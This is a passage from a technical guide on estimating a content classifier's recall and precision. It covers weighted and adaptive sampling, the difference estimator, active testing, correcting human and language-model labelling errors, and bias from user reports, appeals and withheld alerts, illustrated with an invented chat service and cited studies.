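| Small digit images, 80 | | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Company data, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data, 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination did worse than plain importance sampling in three rows. The difference is well within simulation error for the photographs and the company data, but it is probably real for the small digit images with 80 labels. Some of the wins are equally uncertain, such as the one with 40 labels. The clearest advantage is on the breast cancer data, where importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling and the strata limited that loss.

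These results may be somewhat optimistic for a new application. The exponent on the score varied from 0.25 to 1 between data sets, and an operator would have to choose it without knowing the true labels. For missed positives, it would also be better to give strata near the threshold more than their proportional share.

### Adapting the probabilities as labels arrive

The best sampling probabilities depend on miss rates that the operator learns only by labelling. In adaptive importance sampling, the operator labels a batch, updates the probabilities and uses them to draw the next batch. Marchant and Rubinstein developed a version for metrics such as precision, recall and F1 in *Needle in a Haystack* (2020).

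Each draw's weight depends on the probabilities the operator used to make it, even if those probabilities later change. Suppose the chat service makes 500 draws that ignore the scores, then 500 in which each near miss is 7.5 times as likely to be drawn as a conversation that isn't a near miss. A near miss has a weight of 990 if it comes from the first batch and about 175 if it comes from the second. On average, each batch contributes 1,485 to the estimated number of misses in the band, giving the correct total of 2,970.

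This works because each draw's weighted result is correct on average whatever the earlier labels were. Recomputing the old weights from the latest probabilities would break this property, because those probabilities depend on the labels already found. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that estimates with the original weights converge on the true value, provided the probabilities do not become too small. Under a further condition, the estimates also approach a normal distribution, which justifies approximate confidence intervals for large samples.

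Simply pooling the labels from a pilot and a follow-up can bias the estimate. Suppose 1% of the items in a stratum are missed positives. The operator labels 50 items, then labels 200 more only if the first 50 include a miss. About 60% of pilots include none, and the operator records a miss rate of zero. In the other pilots the miss rate is at least 2%, and the extra labels tend to pull the estimate back towards 1%. The pooled estimate therefore averages only about 0.5%. The pilot allocation in Wei and colleagues' simulation can cause a smaller bias of the same kind, because a stratum with no misses in its pilot tends to get fewer further labels.

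Marchant and Rubinstein choose which items to label next by sorting them into 256 score bins and arranging the bins in a tree, so that a label in one bin also changes the expected rate in neighbouring bins. They tested the method 1,000 times on each of seven data sets. One contained 53,753 pairs of product records, with one match for every 1,075 non-matches. Random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches.

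After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method had the lowest error in F1, or tied for it, on six of the seven data sets. When the initial scores were accurate, importance sampling with fixed probabilities did about as well. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's experiments, adaptive importance sampling had a relative efficiency of 12.8 on MNIST with 1,400 labels, compared with 9.3 for their fixed design. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, the adaptive method was less efficient, at 1.2 compared with 1.7. Adapting is worthwhile when the early batches contain enough errors to learn from, which would take thousands of labels in the chat service.

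### The difference estimator

Scores can also improve an estimate after the operator has drawn the sample. The difference estimator predicts the label of every item in the pool and then uses the labelled items to correct the total:

estimated missed positives = Σ p̂ᵢ over the whole rejected pool + Σ (Yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled items,

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that item i is positive and Yᵢ is 1 if a person finds that it is. On average, the second sum equals the true total minus the predicted total, so errors in the predictions cancel. Machine-learning researchers call the method prediction-powered inference. Fogliato and colleagues point out that for an average it is the same as the older estimator from survey statistics.

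Suppose the predictions for the chat service's rejected pool add up to 6,000 missed positives, an overestimate. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations they would add up to about 6.1 on average, but in the operator's sample they add up to 6.5. The labellers find four misses. Each conversation has a weight of 990, so the correction is 990 × (4 − 6.5), or −2,475, and the estimate is 3,525. This is lower than the 3,960 obtained by weighting the four misses alone, because the sample contained slightly riskier conversations than the pool.

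The predictions must not come from a model trained on the labels used for the correction. Such a model may fit those labels closely but predict the rest of the pool badly, which would make the correction too small. An operator with few labels can train on one half and correct with the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

Fogliato and colleagues show that, with a simple random sample and predictions that are accurate probabilities, the method reduces the variance by the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. When positives are rare, this share is approximately the average predicted probability of the actual positives. The chat service's missed positives have an average predicted probability of about 4.5%, so the variance would fall by only about 4%, and the standard error would fall from 1,976 to 1,935. Dividing the labels between the two bands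 in proportion to their size gives the same result.

This limits what the classifier's own scores can achieve. If the classifier flags every item whose true probability of being positive is above 50%, its missed positives all have probabilities below 50%, so the difference estimator cannot halve the variance with those scores. A stronger second model could halve it if it identified most of the missed positives. Predictions also help more with estimating overall accuracy on tasks where errors are common and a model can identify doubtful answers.

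Fogliato and colleagues' image experiments were of that kind. With good predictions, the best methods reduced the squared error about tenfold on some tasks and not at all on others. Predictions taken directly from the model sometimes made the difference estimator much worse than a plain average. After calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed rates, the estimator was never worse than the average. But the calibration used the true labels of half of each data set, far more labels than an operator would have.

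The difference estimator added almost nothing once the sample was stratified by the same predictions. Predictions within a narrow stratum are nearly equal, so they cannot separate its positive items from its negative ones. An operator who can still choose the sample should therefore start by stratifying it. The difference estimator is more useful when the labels already exist, or when a better model becomes available after labelling.

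### Active testing

Active testing selects test items to label one at a time, using a model to predict where errors are likely, and then weights the labelled items to correct for the selection. Two 2026 papers found that it can do worse than random sampling and proposed different remedies.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with the difference estimator. A strong model predicts the answer to every test item, and these predictions are used to calculate an expected loss, which estimates how wrong the tested model is on that item. The method takes each labelled item's true loss and subtracts λ times the amount by which the item's expected loss exceeds the pool average. It favours items for which the remainder is expected to be large, and mixes in some uniform sampling so that no item's selection probability gets too close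 to zero. With λ at 0 the method is ordinary active testing, and with λ at 1 it gives the predictions full weight.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the combined method on four numerical prediction tasks and two image sets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. On the images, ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because the model guiding it predicted the losses poorly. The combined method usually did better than both, but on one image set it did no better than random sampling when it relied fully on the predictions. With very small samples, a method that filled in all the missing labels with predictions sometimes had a lower error, despite its bias. The combined method's 90% intervals were narrower than those of the other methods and needed no more labels to reach their intended coverage. All of the tests measured average loss, so they are only indirect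 evidence about recall for rare positives.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) abandoned individual weights in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They used a small language model to predict which questions a larger one would get wrong. When the small model was confident about a question on which the large one was unsure, that question had a low probability of being chosen and a huge weight. As a result, active testing with individual weights did not beat uniform sampling on any of four question sets.

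Their alternative uses strata. The small model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five strata by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then gives each stratum labels in proportion to

N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where N is the number of questions and p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Within each stratum, the method draws questions at random. This achieved the same precision as uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On one set of general-knowledge questions, for example, 144 labels did the work of 200.

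The square root is never above 0.5, so the constant 0.75 keeps any stratum's sampling rate to at most about 1.7 times another's. This worked well for the question sets, where errors are fairly common. In the chat service, sampling near misses at 1.7 times the rate of other rejected conversations would lower the standard error of missed positives from 1,976 to about 1,650, which is roughly half the improvement that Neyman allocation offers.

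## Errors made by human and automated labellers

The methods so far treat every label as correct, but people misread conversations and disagree about borderline ones. Wrongly marking a negative conversation as positive distorts the recall estimate far more than overlooking a positive one.

### Small error rates in a large pool

Suppose a labeller at the invented chat service marks one in 1,000 truly negative conversations as positive and makes no other mistakes. The rejected pool contains 986,040 true negatives, so the weighted labels would add about 986 false misses to the 3,960 real ones. Estimated recall would fall from 66.9% to 61.8%.

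| Labeller's false positive rate | False misses | Share of recorded misses that are false | Estimated recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 2% | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.1% | 986 | 20% | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 4,930 | 55% | 47.4% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 9,860 | 71% | 36.7% | 80.2% |

Precision hardly changes, because the flagged pool has only 2,000 true negatives for the labeller to get wrong.

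In general, let f be the share of true negatives that the labeller marks as positive, and r the share of true positives that the labeller recognises (the labeller's sensitivity). If both rates are the same in the two pools, then on average

estimated recall = (r × TP + f × FP) / (r × P + f × N),

where TP and FP are the classifier's true and false positives, and P and N are all the positives and negatives in the population. When f is small, this is approximately the true recall divided by 1 + (f/r) × (N/P). N/P is about 83 in the chat service, so the labeller's false positive rate has an effect 83 times its size. To keep the error in recall below one percentage point, a labeller with perfect sensitivity could wrongly mark no more than about one negative in 5,400.

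Overlooked positives have a milder effect on estimated recall. If f is zero, r cancels out of the recall formula. A labeller who overlooks a fifth of the positives in both pools will record 6,400 true positives and 3,168 misses, so estimated recall will still be 66.9%, although estimated precision will drop to 64%. The cancellation fails if people also find the positives missed by the classifier harder to recognise. If the labeller overlooks a fifth of those but none of the flagged positives, estimated recall will be 71.6%.

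Labelling more conversations does not remove the bias caused by labelling errors, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. If a labeller marks 1% of negatives as positive, even a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 55%.

Oversampling the near misses makes the estimate sensitive to labelling errors elsewhere in the pool. Under the Neyman split of 1,000 labels, a false miss adds about 1,300 to the estimated number of missed positives if it falls outside the near-miss band, but only 178 if it falls inside. If the labeller's false positive rate is 0.1%, about half of the misses recorded outside the band would be false. Rechecking each of them is therefore worthwhile, but it can introduce its own bias, as shown below.

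### Labellers who see the model's decision

A labeller who knows the classifier's decision may defer to it, which makes both estimates too high. If a classifier has 80% precision and 67% recall, and labellers accept half of its false flags and half of its wrong rejections but make no other errors, estimated precision will be 90% and estimated recall about 82%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly suggestions influence labellers. They recruited 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as a list or already highlighted in the answer form. The suggestions did not make people faster, but most groups that saw them reported more confidence in their answers. The suggestions also strongly shifted people's labels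 towards the model's. Using those labels as the answer key significantly raised the model's measured performance.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the result, since people given suggestions did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often. People also did not rate the suggestions as notably less helpful when told that they came from AI. Many excerpts had several defensible answers, so the drift is probably smaller for clear-cut labels. But whether a rejected conversation counts as a miss often depends on borderline cases.

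The labelling tool should hide the classifier's score, its decision and any sign of enforcement, such as a removal notice. It should also mix flagged and rejected conversations in random order, as in the audit of the Polish newspaper index, because a labeller who knows that a whole batch was rejected will expect to find nothing in it.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked a ranking of security risks, drawn up by a community of practitioners, against 6,639 reports of real incidents. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson recorded the label that one reviewer gave each of 1,200 incidents from the text alone, and the final label the reviewer chose after seeing the three models' votes.

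The blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels overrode it on only 553 incidents, or 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the consensus at least about 340 times after seeing it. Some switches were probably corrections, because the categories overlap and a reader can easily overlook the best fit, but others may have been deference to the models. Nobody else labelled the incidents, so the data don't show how many switches were of each kind. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation. They published the blind label, the consensus and the final label separately, so other people can recompute the results with either set of human labels.

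### Double review and the trouble with re-checking surprises

Two people can label each conversation independently, with a third deciding where they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three. Suppose each person labels 1% of negatives as positive and misses 20% of positives. If their errors are independent, the majority label will be wrong for only 0.03% of negatives and about 10% of positives. Estimated recall would be 65.1%, compared with 33.0% from a single labeller. The third person should see neither the classifier's decision nor who gave which label.

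Labellers' errors are rarely independent, because an ambiguous conversation can mislead everyone who reads it. Dobi and colleagues compared the majority label of three human reviewers at Pinterest with the label of a single reviewer, using experts' labels as the standard. In two policy areas, the majority's false positive rate was 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower, and its sensitivity was 3.3 and 2.8 points higher. Single reviewers must therefore have marked at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the negatives in those test sets as positive. The test sets may have contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic.

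Double review is expensive, so an operator may re-check only the labels that contradict the classifier. Suppose labellers miss 20% of positives and mark 0.1% of negatives as positive, and an expert who makes no mistakes re-checks every label that contradicts the classifier.

| | Before the re-check | After the re-check | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled positive | 6,402 | 8,002 | 8,000 |
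| Rejected, labelled positive | 4,154 | 3,168 | 3,960 |
| Estimated recall | 60.6% | 71.6% | 66.9% |

The expert restores the 1,600 flagged positives that the labellers overlooked and removes the 986 false misses. But the labellers also overlooked 792 positives that the classifier missed, and nobody re-checks those because the labellers and the classifier agreed on them. Every correction the expert makes changes a label to match the classifier's prediction, so the procedure favours the classifier even when the expert is always right.

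Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis or discrepant testing. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also cites it as an example of a practice that introduces bias.

For recall, a safer rule is to re-check every positive label in both pools. This removes the false misses, and overlooked positives do not bias the estimate if labellers overlook the same share in each pool. In the example, estimated recall would be 6,400/9,568, or 66.9%. Estimated precision would still be too low, so the operator would also need to re-check all or a random sample of the flagged conversations labelled negative, but should keep those corrections out of the recall estimate. If the two shares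 may differ, the operator also needs to re-check a random sample of the negative labels in the rejected pool.

### Correcting a language model's labels

Language models can label far more conversations than people can. Their errors matter in the same way, but an operator who measures the error rates can correct for them. If a share θ of a pool is truly positive, the share that the model labels positive is on average

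measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a language model labels all 990,000 rejected conversations, recognising 90% of the positives and wrongly marking 0.1% of the negatives as positive. It will label 3,564 of the classifier's misses and 986 negatives as positive, which together are 0.4596% of the rejected conversations. The correction gives (0.4596% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.4%, the true false omission rate.

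In practice, people have to estimate f by checking some of the model's labels, and a small error in f matters when the measured share is small. The next table shows what happens if r is known and people check 1,000 random true negatives from the rejected pool.

| Wrong labels among 1,000 negatives | How often this happens | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 66.9% |
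| 2 | 18.4% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 92.4% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | impossible: fewer than zero misses |

An impossible result, such as a negative count, indicates that the assumed error rates do not fit the data. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluates software that looks for signs of stroke in head scans. It repeats a related correction 50,000 times with error rates drawn from a plausible range, discards the draws that give negative counts, and reports the share kept.

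The correction also becomes unstable when r − f is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. This difference, called Youden's J, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses.

### Pinterest's rule for when to correct

Pinterest's daily estimates of rule-breaking content rely on a language model's labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a model with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% will give an estimated prevalence of about 0.19%, which is 90% too high. If the model detected only half of the positives, the estimate would be 50% too high, so a worse labeller would produce a more accurate estimate. Missed positives lower the estimate only by their share of all positives, but the relative overestimate from false positives grows without limit as prevalence falls. Pinterest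 therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

The uncorrected figure is normally published. The rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the difference between the model's labels and human labels is close to the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. For the chat service's rejected pool, a tenth of the measured prevalence is about 0.046%, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would call for correction.

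The rule is sensible, but checking it takes many human labels. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.046%, people would have to check about 6,500 negatives and find no errors. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their human checks by the number of negatives needed.

When the reported prevalence rises suspiciously, the team has the model label the same sample again and sends experts the positives that most affect the estimate. If the experts confirm that the model's errors caused the rise, the team re-estimates the error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. This is better than overturning only the labels the experts reviewed, which would lower the estimate without adding back the positives the model missed.

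Changing the language model that labels the samples can shift the estimates in a way that looks like a change in the traffic, because models differ in sensitivity. In one policy area, the sensitivity of individual language models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it.

### Intervals for a model's judgements

An interval that counts only the items a language model has labelled ignores the uncertainty in the model's error rates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes both. Its main part comes from the approximate variance

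[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where p is the measured share among n items labelled by the model, and people have checked m₀ true negatives and m₁ true positives. They also add artificial successes and failures to each count, which improves coverage in small samples.

In one simulation, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% judged whether 1,000 answers were correct, and people checked its judgements on another 200. Intervals based on the uncorrected share of answers judged correct almost never contained the true share, except where false positives and false negatives happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

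On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

When people are going to check labels anyway, an operator could use their labels directly instead of using them to correct an estimate made from the model's labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the corrected estimate is more precise, assuming the model can label unlimited items. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, although one did on an easier benchmark.

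For the chat service's rejected pool, their condition requires a very low false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, each human check is worth about 2.4 direct human labels. The advantage disappears at a false positive rate of about 0.29%. At 1%, the corrected estimate needs more than three times as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the model.

### Error rates borrowed from elsewhere

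Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the human-checked items contain a different share of positives from the items being measured, as long as the model's error rates are the same on both. When that condition holds, the error rates can be measured once and reused.

Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison of two systems less accurate if the correction uses the same error rates for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two small language models answered biology questions and two larger models judged the answers. The first small model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. The corrected estimates put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected estimates, at 12.7 and 11.5 points behind,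 were also in the wrong direction but closer to the truth.

The judges were much worse at assessing the first model's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for the other model. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points. A version of prediction-powered inference, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

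Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. These figures clearly indicated a problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two systems were almost equally accurate. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference between the systems for both judges. Passing this check is therefore necessary but not enough to justify sharing error rates.

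An operator faces the same risk when comparing two classifiers or two months, and even when estimating a single recall figure. A labeller's errors are convenient to measure among flagged conversations, where positives are easy to find, but the negatives there tend to resemble positives. If the language model wrongly marks 5% of those negatives as positive, subtracting 5% from a measured share of 0.46% in the rejected pool gives a negative estimate of the number of misses.

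People should therefore check a random subsample of the items the model labelled and apply the same sampling weights. Suppose the model wrongly marks 1% of negatives in the near-miss band but only 0.05% elsewhere, which averages 0.095% over the rejected pool. If people check the 1,000 conversations from the Neyman split and ignore the weights, they will estimate a false positive rate of about 0.30%, which gives a corrected recall of 82.7%. With the weights, the corrected recall will be 66.9% on average. Dobi and colleagues draw Pinterest's human checks from the same probability design for this reason.

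### When the labeller and the classifier share blind spots

Labelling errors that are unrelated to the classifier's own errors usually make it look worse than it is. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that when a test and its reference standard both depend on experts' unreliable readings, the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity are too low. Errors that the labeller shares with the classifier make the classifier look better than it is. If a language model labels half of the classifier's false flags as positive and half of its missed positives as negative, precision will appear to be 90% and recall 82.0%, as with the deferential labellers, even if the language model is never shown the classifier's decisions. Two models can easily share errors when they were trained on similar data, or when one produced the other's training labels.

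Adding more language models may not expose a labelling error, because the models may all share it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested seven language models on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labelled, and found that all seven tended to mistake direct address for toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 12% of those without the word "you" as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. The rates for a single human rater were 6% and 10%. Replacing "you" with "they" removed many of the false alarms.

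Haiku tended to mislabel comments as toxic when they addressed someone. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so this error created a false trend. In Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas in the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, and so did letting it reason for longer.

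The Rogan–Gladen correction raised the false trend to 2.02 points per level because it subtracts the same false positive rate at every depth, which leaves the slope unchanged, and then divides by J, about 0.46. Measuring overall agreement with people would not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller could have a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 with the crowd (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and still produce a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

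Yue and Vance's proposed remedy combines score-based sampling with a form of the difference estimator, so the estimated trend is unbiased relative to the human labels whatever errors the model makes. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. The chat service would need many more to estimate recall, because only 4 in 1,000 of its rejected conversations are positive, compared with 76 in 1,000 of the comments.

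## Labels from user reports, appeals and overridden alerts

Services also collect labels without drawing a sample. A user reports a conversation, an author appeals a removal, a doctor ignores a computer's advice, or an analyst opens something that looks odd, and a person then finds out the item's true label. These labels take little extra work to collect, but nobody fixed the inclusion probabilities beforehand, so the operator has to guess the weights. Whether a guess can work depends on why these items got labels and others did not.

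### What decided which items got labels

Sometimes items reach reviewers for a reason unrelated to the items themselves. Suppose the invented chat service assigns conversations to servers at random, and a faulty server sends all of its conversations to the review team. If 5,000 rejected conversations arrive this way, about 20 will be missed positives, the same 0.4% as in the whole rejected pool. The operator can treat the 5,000 as a simple random sample of that pool.

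In other cases, recorded features explain which conversations were labelled. Suppose analysts open 10% of the near misses and 0.1% of the other rejected conversations, choosing by score alone. On average they will find 297 missed positives among 4,950 near misses and one among about 940 others. The raw share of positives among the opened conversations, 5%, is far too high as an estimate for all rejected conversations, but weights of 10 and 1,000 give the correct estimate of about 3,960 missed positives. The operator can calculate these weights afterwards, as long as every score band has some labels.

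No such correction works if, among items with the same recorded features, the chance of being labelled still depends on the true class. Users can read a conversation, so they are more likely to report one that contains a threat than a harmless one with the same score. Statisticians call the three situations missing completely at random, missing at random (the assumption behind the Begg–Greenes correction) and missing not at random.

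### When users report missed positives more often

Suppose users report 10% of the missed positives in the near-miss band and 2% of the negatives there. In the rest of the rejected pool, they report 1% and 0.2%. In both parts of the pool, they are five times as likely to report a missed positive as a negative. The table shows the average result if people review every report.

| | Near-miss band | Rest of the pool | Total |
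|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected conversations | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Missed positives | 2,970 | 990 | 3,960 |
| Reported missed positives | 297 | 9.9 | 307 |
| Reported negatives | 931 | 1,879 | 2,810 |
| Positive share of reports | 24.2% | 0.52% | 9.8% |
| Missed positives, estimated by band | 12,000 | 4,900 | 16,900 |

An operator who applied the overall share of 9.8% to the whole pool would estimate recall at 7.6%. Weighting by score band raises the estimate to 32.1%, still less than half of the true 66.9%. The weights correct for users reporting near misses more often than other conversations. But within each band, users are still five times as likely to report a positive as a negative, which multiplies the odds of a positive among that band's reports by five.

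An operator who knew the size of that preference could divide the odds by it and recover the right answer. But the reports fit any of these assumptions equally well:

| Assumed preference for reporting positives | Missed positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,900 | 32.1% |
| 2 times | 9,280 | 46.3% |
| 5 times | 3,960 | 66.9% |
| 10 times | 2,030 | 79.8% |
| 20 times | 1,030 | 88.6% |

Each row predicts the same number of reported positives and negatives in each band, so collecting more reports would not help the operator choose between the rows. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which selection depends on the unseen values, another model without that dependence fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the unseen values,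 which here are the labels of the unreported conversations. Recording more features may reduce the preference, but the operator cannot tell from the reports whether any of it remains.

### Appeals

Appeals cause a similar problem for precision. Suppose 20% of the chat service's users appeal when it flags them wrongly, and 5% appeal when it flags them correctly. The 2,000 wrong flags and the 8,000 correct ones then lead to 400 appeals each. Reviewers overturn half of the appealed flags, which makes precision look like 50% instead of 80%. If the reviewers decided correctly, at least 400 of the 10,000 flags were wrong, so precision is at most 96%.

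Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. If the overturned bans date from the same period, at least 0.4% of bans were wrong, although a classifier may not have been behind all of them. In the previous half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, but the published counts can't show whether bans became less accurate, reviewers became more lenient, or a different mix of users appealed.

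According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, estimated from labelled samples of the content Meta acted on rather than from appeals. The figures cover different services and regions, but they are compatible. If 9% of decisions were wrong and users appealed wrong decisions a little over four times as often as correct ones, 30% of appeals would succeed.

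### Alerts that prevent their own labels

A deployed model can also prevent labels from being created. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies models that alert doctors when a laboratory test's result is predictable, so that they can skip the test. If the doctor skips it, there is no result to use as a label.

They began with simulated data sets of 10,000 patients and a model whose probabilities were exactly right. In each of five scenarios, they hid some of the labels in a different way and calculated the metrics from the remaining labels.

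| Which patients were more likely to have a label | Recall | Precision | AUC | Predicted risks appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels hidden at random) | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | correct |
| Those the model was unsure about | 63% | 63% | 0.68 | correct |
| Those the model was confident about | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | correct |
| Those who were truly negative | 75% | 61% | 0.84 | too high |
| Those who were truly positive | 75% | 86% | 0.84 | too low |

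The top row has the true values. When selection depended on the patient's features, recall and precision were both wrong, but the predicted risks still matched the observed rates. This is because patients with the same features had the same chance of a label whether or not they were positive. When selection depended only on true class, recall was still correct, as it is in a set balanced by true class. Recall estimated from user reports would be correct in the same way only if users reported flagged and missed positives equally often. They probably report blatant cases more often, and a classifier also catches those more easily.

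Weighting corrected the metrics in all five scenarios, but only because the simulation supplied the true selection probabilities. In the last two scenarios, those probabilities depend on the label, so no operator would know them.

Corbin and colleagues then trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether blood tests for hematocrit, troponin and sodium would give abnormal results. They simulated alerts on 10,000 tests of each kind from 2020. The alerts removed the labels of the tests that were easiest to predict, as in the table's second row, and the naive AUC was up to 20% too low. A hospital that monitored the model this way might stop using it even though it was working well.

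When a doctor overrides an alert and orders the test anyway, the result provides a label. Corbin and colleagues treat these overridden alerts as unlabelled and have the software withhold a random share of alerts. Weighting the overridden alerts' labels by the overall override rate would be unreliable, because doctors may override an alert for reasons that the records don't contain. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, each test with a withheld alert gets a weight of 20, and tests that would not have triggered an alert keep a weight of one. In the simulations, the weighted AUC was right on average whether the software withheld 1% of alerts or 99%. Estimation could be harder in a real hospital, because doctors who had learned from earlier alerts might stop ordering some tests.

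### The cost and ethics of random selection

Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate noisier. When 1% of alerts are withheld instead of 5%, each test with a withheld alert stands for 100 tests instead of 20, and the standard error of a weighted count of such tests is a little over twice as large.

Whether withholding an alert is acceptable depends on what the alert would have prevented. Here, the patient has at most an unnecessary blood test that the doctor had already ordered. If the chat service ignored a random 5% of its flags, it would leave about 400 true positives without a response. It doesn't need to ignore any, because a person can label a flagged conversation after the service has acted on it. The service lacks labels for rejected conversations, and can get them by sending a random sample of those conversations to reviewers. This delays no intervention, but reviewers would read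 private conversations that nothing had marked as suspicious, so the operator should limit who has access and how many conversations they read.

Some actions prevent anyone from learning the true label. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so it would have to let some suspicious payments through to measure the classifier's precision. It could do this more often for small payments than for large ones, as long as it recorded each payment's probability of being let through. If it can't safely let through any payment above a certain size, the estimate has to exclude those payments. In medicine, the definitive test can harm the patient, and testing even a random sample of patients with negative results would expose mostly healthy people to that risk.

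Pinterest uses known selection probabilities in production. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens posts for low quality after simpler models have dealt with the easy cases. It passes posts with low scores and sends the others to human reviewers. Passed posts get labels mainly through an audit, and the system logs each post's audit probability and whether its label came from the audit or from ordinary review. Weighting by those probabilities gives an estimate of the miss rate, which is the share of low-quality posts that the model passed. The model passed 42.0% of the posts it screened, compared with 20.5% for the previous system, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower.

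Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it, because a miss with a capped weight counts for fewer posts than it represents. The miss rate covers only the difficult posts that reached the model, so it does not measure recall across everything on Pinterest.

### Prostate screening with three tests

In the prostate cancer study that Day and colleagues analysed, the results of an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test determined who was offered a biopsy. The table compares Begg–Greenes estimates for all 403 men with estimates from the 166 who had a biopsy.

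| | MRI | Ultrasound | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, biopsied men only | 87.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Recall, adjusted | 87.9% | 56.3% | 36.4% |
| Specificity, biopsied men only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 80.7% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 78.9% | 78.0% | 91.6% |

Seventeen of the men without a biopsy had a positive result but withdrew. They did not know which test was positive, and their recorded characteristics were similar to those of the men who stayed, so it is reasonable to assume a similar rate of cancer. The other 220 were negative on all three tests. Only one man with three negative tests had a biopsy, which found no significant cancer, and the adjustment assigns that result to all 220.

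The adjusted recall is therefore much less certain than it looks. If five of those 220 men had cancer, the recall of MRI would be about 69% instead of 88%, while its specificity would hardly change. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* concludes that recall and specificity cannot be estimated when nobody who is negative on every test gets the definitive check. A single biopsy makes the calculation possible but adds little information.

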